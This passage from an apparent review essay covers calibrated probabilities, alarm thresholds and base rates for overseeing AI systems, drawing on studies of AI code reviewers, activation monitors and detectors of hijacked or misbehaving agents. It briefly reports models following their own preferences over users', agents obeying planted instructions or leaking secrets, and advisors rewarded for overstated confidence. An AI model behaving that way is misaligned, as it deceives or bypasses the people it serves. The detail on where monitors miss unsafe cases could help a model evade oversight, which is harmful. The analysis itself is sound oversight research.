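If an AI's probability makes some decisions worse, the simplest remedy is to withhold it for those decisions. Agarwal and colleagues calculated which cases should go to the AI alone, to a radiologist alone, or to a radiologist with the AI's help, based on the harm from mistakes and the cost of the radiologist's time. Most cases were best left to either the AI or the radiologist alone. If radiologists had correctly combined the AI's probability with their own judgment, many more cases would have gone to a radiologist with the AI's help, so the result is partly a case for better training.

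This is one of the few analyses here that account for the costs of decisions, but it assumes that the AI may diagnose some patients by itself. Where rules or caution prevent that, the remaining choice is whether to show the radiologist the AI's probability. The results suggest showing probabilities close to zero and hiding intermediate ones. But radiologists who knew this rule could infer that a missing probability was intermediate, and the experiment did not test how they would respond.

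Wolczynski, Saar-Tsechansky and Wang (2024), in *The Value of AI Advice*, propose a more general rule for experts who make a first judgment and then hear from an AI. The AI should offer advice only when the expected improvement in the decision is worth the time. Advice that agrees with the expert's first judgment cannot change it, and disagreement takes time to resolve. The expert may also reject good advice or accept bad advice.

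A simplified version for yes/no questions shows what this requires. When the expert and the AI disagree, exactly one of them is right. Let r be the chance that it is the AI, a the chance that the expert accepts its advice, L the cost of a wrong decision and k the cost of the time spent on the disagreement. Switching to the AI's answer changes the chance of being right from 1 − r to r. If the expert is equally likely to accept good and bad advice, the AI should speak up when

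**a(2r − 1)L > k.**

Suppose a mistake costs $1,000, the expert accepts 40% of such advice, and each piece takes the expert ten minutes to consider, at a cost of $50. Advice that is 60% likely to be right is worth $80 on average, so the AI should give it. Advice that is 55% likely to be right is worth only $40, less than the expert's time, so the AI should withhold it, even though the AI is more likely than the expert to be right.

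Wolczynski and colleagues tested a fuller version of this idea on real data with simulated experts, whose behaviour they based on earlier studies of how people take advice. The selective advisors added more value than ordinary ones and avoided making the experts worse off. Real experts might respond differently, and the method needs records of each expert's accuracy, confidence and willingness to change their mind. It also trains the AI to give advice the expert will find convincing, which could reward overstated confidence unless someone keeps checking the AI's calibration.

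*Should I stay or should I show?* (2026) applies selective disclosure to prediction sets, using records of how people labelled images with and without the sets. The data come from real people rather than simulated experts, but those people were not working with an advisor that sometimes withheld its prediction set.

When an AI withholds advice, its designer has also decided how much an error matters compared with the expert's time. A hospital could reasonably make that decision for its staff, but a patient might object if they learned afterwards that the AI had put their chance of a serious illness at 40% and nobody had seen the figure. The AI could reduce this problem by keeping the number available on request.

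Another option is to record the doctor's estimate first and let software combine it with the AI's. Agarwal and colleagues calculated that a statistical formula using both would have been more accurate than 86% of their radiologists, while the AI alone was more accurate than 78%. The formula can allow for the overlap between the two sources, which the radiologists failed to do. However, it depends on honest estimates, and Agarwal and colleagues warn that doctors might report different ones if they knew how the software would use them.

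## Tests of the probabilities and alarms that AI reviewers and monitors give

An overseer who applies the cost-loss rule needs a probability that depends only on the evidence. If the AI gives an alarm instead, the overseer needs to know how often such alarms are wrong. Several studies from 2026 tested AI reviewers and monitors on these points and found faults that ordinary accuracy scores do not show.

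### Probabilities that change with the stated costs

Software companies increasingly have AI models review code that other AI models wrote. In *When Policies Change Probabilities*, Kudum, Corbett and colleagues (2026) tested whether a reviewer's estimate of risk stays the same when only the consequences of a mistake change. They took 360 reported problems from open-source Python projects and chose two AI-written patches for each, one that had passed an automated test and one that had failed it. Four AI reviewers, based on DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Grok-4.3, Mistral Medium 3.5 and GPT-5.5, gave 15,792 responses on these 720 patches. The reviewers could read each patch and the code around it but could not run anything.

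In the main comparison, each reviewer judged the same patch under two prompts. Both prompts contained the same evidence, including a warning or an all-clear from a separate AI monitor. Each time, the reviewer had to estimate the probability that the patch would fail and decide whether to accept it. Under one prompt, accepting a failing patch and rejecting a working one were equally bad. Under the other, accepting a failing patch was ten times as bad as rejecting a working one, and the prompt included the resulting decision threshold.

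If p is the probability that the patch fails, the expected penalty is 10p for accepting it and 1 − p for rejecting it. Rejecting is better when 10p is greater than 1 − p, which means **p > 1/11**, or about 9%. (Adding 1 to the penalties for accepting and for rejecting a failing patch doesn't change which choice is better, and it gives the usual cost-loss rule with C = 1 and L = 11.) With equal penalties, the threshold is 1/2. Switching from equal penalties to these therefore changes the right decision on a patch with a 20% chance of failing from accept to reject, but the probability given should still be 20%.

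The reported probabilities moved by an average of 13.6 to 16.9 percentage points between the two answers, depending on the reviewer, and the answers were identical for only 8.5% to 31% of patches.

Some of this movement is noise, because a model often gives different answers to the same prompt. Kudum and colleagues measured the noise by repeating some prompts unchanged. The table shows the average movement on this smaller set, in percentage points.

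| Reviewer | After changing the penalty | After repeating the same prompt | Difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 17.4 | 15.4 | 2.0 (−2.7 to 6.6) |
| Grok | 9.0 | 5.2 | 3.8 (1.3 to 6.6) |
| Mistral | 11.4 | 4.6 | 6.8 (4.7 to 9.5) |
| GPT-5.5 | 15.4 | 10.5 | 4.9 (2.9 to 6.9) |

The penalty clearly affected three of the reviewers, while DeepSeek's result is within its normal variation. The penalty itself accounts for only about 2 to 7 points, much less than the total movement. The noise is also a problem, because an estimate that moves by 15 points when someone asks again is not much use for deciding whether a risk is above 9%.

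The reviewers also responded to information that should have changed their estimates. When the prompt gave the failure rate for patches as 10% instead of 50%, the reported probabilities fell by 9 to 24 points.

Mistral's answers give a clue to how costs can influence the probability a model reports. When the monitor had given an all-clear, Mistral reported exactly the 1/11 threshold stated in the prompt as its probability in 37 of 80 cases, and it decided to reject the patch in all 37. It never gave that number for the same patches when the prompt did not contain it. The model may have copied the number, shifted its estimate towards it, or decided to reject and then given a probability to match. The experiment can't distinguish these explanations.

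### Worse than rejecting everything

Each problem had one working and one failing patch, so under the tenfold penalty, rejecting both gives a loss of 1 and accepting both gives a loss of 10. The table shows the average loss per problem from the reviewers' own decisions and from a program that applied the 1/11 threshold to their probabilities.

| Reviewer | Own decisions | Program, using tenfold-penalty probabilities | Program, using equal-penalty probabilities |
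|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 2.55 | 2.40 | 1.13 |
| Grok | 1.37 | 1.24 | 1.00 |
| Mistral | 2.48 | 2.44 | 1.01 |
| GPT-5.5 | 3.74 | 3.53 | 1.08 |

All four reviewers did worse than a rule of rejecting every patch. Accepting a working patch saves 1 and accepting a failing one adds 10, so a reviewer has to accept more than ten working patches for each failing one to beat that rule. Three of the reviewers moved in the wrong direction, reporting lower risks on average when the penalty for accepting a failing patch went up.

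Models can also fail to act on their own probabilities. *Diagnosing and Improving Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) cites research in which models with well-calibrated probabilities still acted inconsistently, and other research in which models tended to follow their own preferences over the user's. This failure was a minor problem here. Grok, Mistral and GPT-5.5 followed the threshold in 88% to 98% of cases, and the program had only slightly lower losses using the same probabilities, so most of the excess loss came from the probabilities.

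The equal-penalty probabilities reduced the losses to between 1.00 and 1.13, mainly because they led the program to accept at most 2.25% of patches. The program never did better than it would have by rejecting them all.

Kudum and colleagues also built a system in which the reviewer reports only the risk, and its prompt mentions no penalties, threshold or decision. A program then calibrates the reviewer's answer, combines it with the monitor's score, and applies the threshold. With equal penalties, this system accepted 58% to 68% of patches and had losses of 0.69 to 0.85. Its losses were about 0.07 lower on average than those of the same system without the monitor. The monitor alone had a loss of 0.83, so most of the system's performance with the three weaker reviewers came from the monitor.

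With the tenfold penalty, the system rejected every patch because the estimates were too weak to identify any safe enough to accept. A reviewer that always answers 50% has a Brier score of 0.25 when half of the patches fail. The four reviewers' risk estimates scored between 0.222 and 0.250 even after calibration. GPT-5.5 had the best score, but its decisions led to the greatest losses under the tenfold penalty, so a company that chose a reviewer by its Brier score and then let it decide would have picked the worst one.

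A program also used the monitor's warnings better than the reviewers did. In a separate test, the prompt included the warning's reliability. A warning that is right 80% of the time for both working and failing patches should multiply the odds of failure by four. In 11 of 12 comparisons, doing this multiplication in code gave more accurate probabilities than asking the reviewer to take the warning into account. The radiologists described earlier had similar trouble combining an AI's evidence with their own.

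The losses depend heavily on the balanced test set, in which half of the patches fail. If only one patch in twenty failed, accepting everything would produce an average loss of 0.5 per patch under the tenfold penalty, and rejecting everything would produce a loss of 0.95. The right probabilities would change too. Evidence that justifies an estimate of 30% in the balanced set would justify only about 2%, and at 2% the patch should be accepted. The study is good evidence that stated penalties can distort a probability, but it therefore does not show that AI reviewers are useless whenever accepting bad code carries a high penalty. OpenAI has also released stronger models since GPT-5.5.

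*Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (2026) describes a system that approves lower-risk code changes by itself and sends the rest to people. It has approved hundreds of thousands of changes. Engineers reversed these a third as often as other changes, and their rate of production incidents was a fiftieth as high. The system only approves the safer changes, so these figures don't show that it reviews code better than people do. When Meta raised the risk limit from the 25th to the 50th percentile, the system approved more changes and Meta saw no loss of safety. This suggests that even an uncalibrated risk score can be useful if someone checks the results at each threshold.

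### A good ranking can still give a useless alarm

Developers often judge a monitor by the area under the ROC curve, which is the chance that a random unsafe case gets a higher score than a random safe one. An overseer needs to know how well the monitor performs at one particular threshold, which can be very different from its overall performance across thresholds.

*From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) studied monitors that read a model's activations, the internal values it computes as it processes text. In one test, an agent based on Qwen2.5-7B, a small and now old model, received tool results that contained planted instructions. Before the agent's next action, the monitor predicted whether the agent would carry them out. The agent attempted each case up to ten times. One monitor had an area under the ROC curve of 0.92 across all the attempts. But at the threshold meant to limit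 false alarms to 5% of cases, it caught none of the 38 cases that included an unsafe attempt.

Suppose, for example, that 8 of 100 safe cases score higher than every unsafe case, and the other 92 score lower than every unsafe case. A random unsafe case then outranks a random safe one 92% of the time. But a threshold that flags at most five of the safe cases has to be above all the unsafe ones, so it catches none of them. The ranking score averages over all pairs of safe and unsafe cases, while the position of a strict threshold depends on the few safe cases with the highest scores.

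The threshold in Gao's test was also stricter than necessary. The monitor flagged none of the 75 cases that included a safe attempt and raised no alarms at all, so it would have met any limit on false alarms.

This result comes from a secondary version of the monitor. The main version caught 2 of the 38 unsafe cases at the same setting. The test also fell short of its plan, which called for at least 40 unsafe cases. The ranking score counts single attempts, while the alarm figures count cases with up to ten attempts each, which makes a strict limit harder to meet. When Gao counted only one attempt per case, a comparison monitor that used the visible text caught 5 of 14 unsafe cases at the 5% setting, compared with 2 of 38 when all attempts were counted.

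Monitors in two other tests had similar ranking scores, 0.96 and 0.93, and caught 64% and 72% of the target cases at the 5% setting. An alarm with a ranking score above 0.9 can therefore be useful or useless.

### From 5% per step to 40% per task

A false-alarm rate also means little until the overseer knows what it counts. Suppose a monitor checks every step of a task and wrongly flags 5% of safe steps. The chance that it leaves a given safe step alone is 0.95. If the steps are independent, the chance that it leaves all ten steps of a safe task alone is 0.95¹⁰, or about 0.60. The chance of at least one false alarm is

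**1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.40.**

If a monitor flags 5% of safe steps, and its errors on different steps are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in a safe 20-step task is 64%. To keep false alarms to 5% of safe ten-step tasks, the monitor could flag only about 0.5% of safe steps.

Steps in real tasks are rarely independent. Suppose a monitor wrongly flags 5% of the steps in safe ten-step tasks. If it always flags all ten steps of a task or none, 5% of tasks have a false alarm, but if it never flags two steps of the same task, 50% do. An overseer therefore can't work out the rate per task from the rate per step, even with more data on single steps.

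Raghav (2026), in *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second*, measured both rates. One AI agent kept asking another for a secret that its operator had told it to protect. A monitor scored each of the second agent's calls (requests to the underlying model) before the agent wrote its reply. With the threshold set to flag 5% of ordinary calls, the monitor caught 31 of 38 leaks, and 24% of the calls it flagged were real leaks. Episodes in which the agent never leaked had a median of 23 scored calls. If flags were independent, 69% of these episodes would have had at least one, but only 59% did, because flags tended to fall in the same episodes.

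Whether this monitor is good enough depends on what happens when it flags a call. If each flagged call goes to a reviewer, the reviewer reads about one in 18 of the calls in harmless episodes, which may be acceptable. If a flag stops the agent, more than half of the harmless episodes end early. Raghav found a stricter threshold that stopped about one in 20 harmless episodes, but it caught only 10 of the 38 leaks. These results are optimistic because Raghav picked the threshold using the test episodes. A threshold chosen on the training episodes stopped 29% of harmless episodes.

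eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reports that OpenAI halts a flagged process unless staff can confirm within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Under that rule, the relevant rate is false alarms per process.

### How many safe cases a limit requires

Suppose an overseer wants false alarms on at most 5% of safe tasks. The overseer can run the monitor on past safe tasks and set the threshold at the highest score it gives on any of them. If those tasks happened to look unusually innocent, the threshold may be too low.

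The true false-alarm rate will be above 5% only if none of the past tasks came from the most suspicious-looking 5% of safe tasks. With m independent tasks, the chance of this is 0.95ᵐ. To be 95% confident in the limit, the overseer needs

0.95ᵐ ≤ 0.05, or m ≥ log 0.05 / log 0.95 ≈ 58.4.

At least 59 independent safe tasks are therefore needed. A 10% limit needs 29, a 1% limit needs 299, and a limit of one in a thousand needs 2,995. Ten attempts at one task do not count as ten independent tasks. These are the minimum numbers for setting any threshold at all, and meeting them does not show how many unsafe tasks the threshold would catch.

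One of Gao's tests, with an agent that used web pages, had only 23 independent safe cases, too few even for a 10% limit. Gao therefore set no threshold, and the monitor raised no alarms. Reporting "no false alarms" would have been true but misleading.

A weaker guarantee needs less data. Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026), in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, compared two ways to limit false alarms over a model's whole output, with an alarm as soon as any step crosses the threshold. One keeps the false-alarm rate within the limit on average over the sets of past cases that the overseer might have collected. If the threshold would have flagged k of n safe outputs, this method requires

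(k + 1)/(n + 1) ≤ 5%.

With k = 0, that takes only 19 safe outputs. But by the calculation above, a threshold based on 19 cases has a 38% chance (0.95¹⁹) of an actual false-alarm rate above 5%. The other method usually needs more cases, but it gives a stronger guarantee: the rate is within the limit with a stated confidence. An overseer who will set a threshold once and use it for a year should prefer the stronger guarantee, because a rate that is acceptable on average over possible data sets may still be too high for the one used.

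Schirmer and colleagues tested both methods on solutions to mathematics problems and on harmful conversations. False alarms stayed within the limits, and on the mathematics problems the alarms came about halfway through the wrong solutions they caught. The share of wrong solutions caught depended on the score used to trigger the alarm. With a limit of about 30% on false alarms, alarms based on scores from a model trained to check each step caught over 90% of the wrong solutions by Mistral-7B, a small model. Alarms based on the probabilities that Mistral-7B gave to its own words caught only about half.

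Both guarantees require future cases to resemble the past ones, but Gao's main monitor was tested on different tasks. It had 100 past safe cases, enough to certify a 10% limit on false alarms, yet it raised false alarms on 14 of 75 cases in the test, or 18.7%. If the past and test cases had been alike, a result that bad would have had less than a 0.2% chance of occurring. The monitor evidently rated safe behaviour on some of the new tasks as more suspicious.

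### Calibrated overall but not for each task

A detector that reports calibrated probabilities would let each overseer choose a threshold without this procedure. Jev, a commercial model from TypeSafe, answers yes/no questions about a text with a probability, and is trained to make those probabilities calibrated. In *Just Ask Jev*, Guo, Deng and colleagues (2026) tested it on 44 benchmarks covering ten kinds of AI misbehaviour, including flattery, deception and following planted instructions.

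Across all the benchmarks pooled together, Jev's probabilities differed from the observed frequencies by an average of 4.7 percentage points, but within individual benchmarks the median gap was 16.8 points. Chance alone would produce a gap of about 7.4 points on tests of this size, and 24 of the 31 benchmarks showed more error than chance could plausibly explain.

Pooling results can hide errors in opposite directions because they cancel out, as with the earlier forecast that was calibrated for a town's roads overall but not for its bridges. Jev ranked cases well within most benchmarks, but its average probability differed from the actual rate of misbehaviour by a median of 12.5 points. A standard method for correcting the base rate without labelled cases made Jev's decisions worse.

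Choosing a threshold from ten labelled cases raised the median F1 score from 0.71 to 0.79. F1 combines the share of failures caught with the share of alarms that are real. The gain came from benchmarks whose labels nobody had validated. On benchmarks with validated labels, the new thresholds lowered the score slightly, so choosing a threshold from ten cases does not dependably improve the score. The probabilities were more useful for deciding which answers to double-check. When Guo and colleagues kept only the half of Jev's decisions with probabilities furthest from 50%, median accuracy rose from 79% to 93%. An overseer could accept those decisions and send the rest to a person.

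### Why most alarms about rare events are false

Even when an alarm's error rates are known and stable, they don't give the probability of trouble. That also depends on the base rate. If H is the share of unsafe cases that the monitor flags, F the share of safe cases that it flags, and s the base rate, Bayes' rule gives

**chance of trouble after an alarm = H·s / [H·s + F·(1 − s)].**

The calculation is easier with odds, because an alarm multiplies the odds of trouble by the hit rate divided by the false-alarm rate (H/F). Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, tested a simple detector that flagged 77.1% of the sessions in which an attacker had taken control of an agent and 19.2% of the safe ones. Its alarm therefore multiplies the odds of a hijacking by about 4. If attackers hijacked 2% of sessions, the detector would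 flag about 15 of the 20 hijacked sessions in every 1,000, and about 188 of the 980 safe ones. Only 7.6% of its alarms would be real, although its area under the ROC curve is 0.88.

*StepShield* (2026) tested a better monitor, an AI judge that flagged 95.4% of the cases in which an agent misbehaved and 5.6% of the others. An alarm from this judge multiplies the odds that the agent misbehaved by 17. The table shows the chance that an alarm from each system is real, assuming the system's error rates stay the same at every base rate.

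| Base rate | Simple detector (77.1%, 19.2%) | AI judge (95.4%, 5.6%) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 80% | 94% |
| 8.1% | 26% | 60% |
| 2% | 7.6% | 26% |
| 1% | 3.9% | 15% |
| 0.1% | 0.4% | 1.7% |

Published tests usually resemble the top rows. In the eleven evaluations of such detectors that Abbasi and colleagues examined, attacks or other anomalies made up between 16% and 86% of the test cases, and none of the evaluations varied that share. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) reports that at least 97% of its detector's alarms were real, but 87% of the test cases were failures. It warns that most alarms would be false at realistic failure rates.

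People often overlook the base rate. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) gives the standard example of breast cancer screening. Suppose a test detects 80% of cancers and correctly clears 90% of healthy women. If 1% of the women screened have cancer, only about 7% of those who test positive have it, but many people, including doctors, answer 80%. An overseer who knows that a monitor "catches 95% of incidents" could easily make the same mistake and assume that 95% of its alarms are real.

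The share of alarms that are real also depends on the kind of safe cases. Abbasi and colleagues' test set included safe sessions that resembled attacks. At the 2% base rate, 11.7% of the simple detector's alarms would be real if all the safe sessions were ordinary, and 3.9% if they all resembled attacks. A company whose agents often do unusual but legitimate work should expect the lower figure.

A stricter alarm threshold doesn't always help. *Positive-Unlabeled Learning for Agent Safety False Alarm Auditing* (Yan, Gao and colleagues, 2026) found that 39% to 58% of the alarms were false in four combinations of monitor and data. The monitors gave true and false alarms similar scores, so no threshold could separate them cleanly.

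At a large company, even a small false-alarm rate produces many false alarms. SecurityBrief New Zealand reports that OpenAI's internal monitor checked tens of millions of coding sessions over five months and raised about 1,000 moderate-severity alerts, many of them from deliberate tests by staff. The AI judge's false-alarm rate of 5.6% would have produced 560,000 false alarms on ten million safe sessions.

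A low probability can still justify a check. With the costs from the earlier database example ($200 for a check, $50,000 for a miss), a check is worthwhile when the chance of a hijack is above 0.4%. At a base rate of 2%, the overseer should check every session, because even one without an alarm from the simple detector has a 0.6% chance of being hijacked. At a base rate below 0.1%, even an alarm doesn't justify a check. The detector can change this overseer's decisions only if the base rate is between about 0.1% and 1.4%.

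### What should accompany an alarm

A useful alarm from the simple detector might read: "There is about an 8% chance that this session was hijacked, assuming that 2% of sessions are. Counting whole sessions, this monitor flags 77% of hijacked ones and 19% of safe ones." This gives the overseer a probability, the base rate it assumes, the unit counted and the error rates.

The overseer can compare the probability with a threshold. Given only the error rates, the overseer would have to apply Bayes' rule, which people often get wrong. But the overseer also needs the error rates to correct the 8% if there is reason to think that the true base rate is 0.1%. The correction is then simple, since odds of 1 to 999 become about 4 to 999, or 0.4%.

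Developers often don't know the base rate, but they can say what they assumed. *PreAct-Bench* (2026), a test of whether models can predict unethical actions, reports how many of a monitor's alarms would be real at a base rate of 8%. It explains that this is the rate of malicious requests from users, the closest available substitute for the rate of misbehaviour by models. Readers who doubt the substitute can use another rate. If plausible base rates run from 0.1% to 2%, and the probability that the alarm is real therefore runs from 0.4% to 7.6%, developers should report that range with the alarm, because the right action may differ between the two ends.

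An alarm's error rates should be counted in the unit the alarm acts on, so if it stops a task, the rates should count tasks. The overseer also needs to know how many independent cases the rates come from, because a monitor with no false alarms in 20 tasks could still have a true false-alarm rate well above 5%. The overseer needs to know, too, whether those cases resemble the current work.

If the monitor has a calibrated score for each session, the probability should come from that score. The 8% is an average over all flagged sessions, and a session that scores just above the threshold is less likely to be hijacked than one that scores far above it.

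The share of unsafe cases that a monitor misses is the hardest of these figures to obtain, because nobody investigates most of the sessions it doesn't flag. OpenAI says its monitor flagged every interaction employees reported separately, but employees can report only what they notice. Checking a random sample of unflagged sessions would help, though if 1 in 1,000 were unsafe, a sample of 1,000 would have a 37% chance of containing none.
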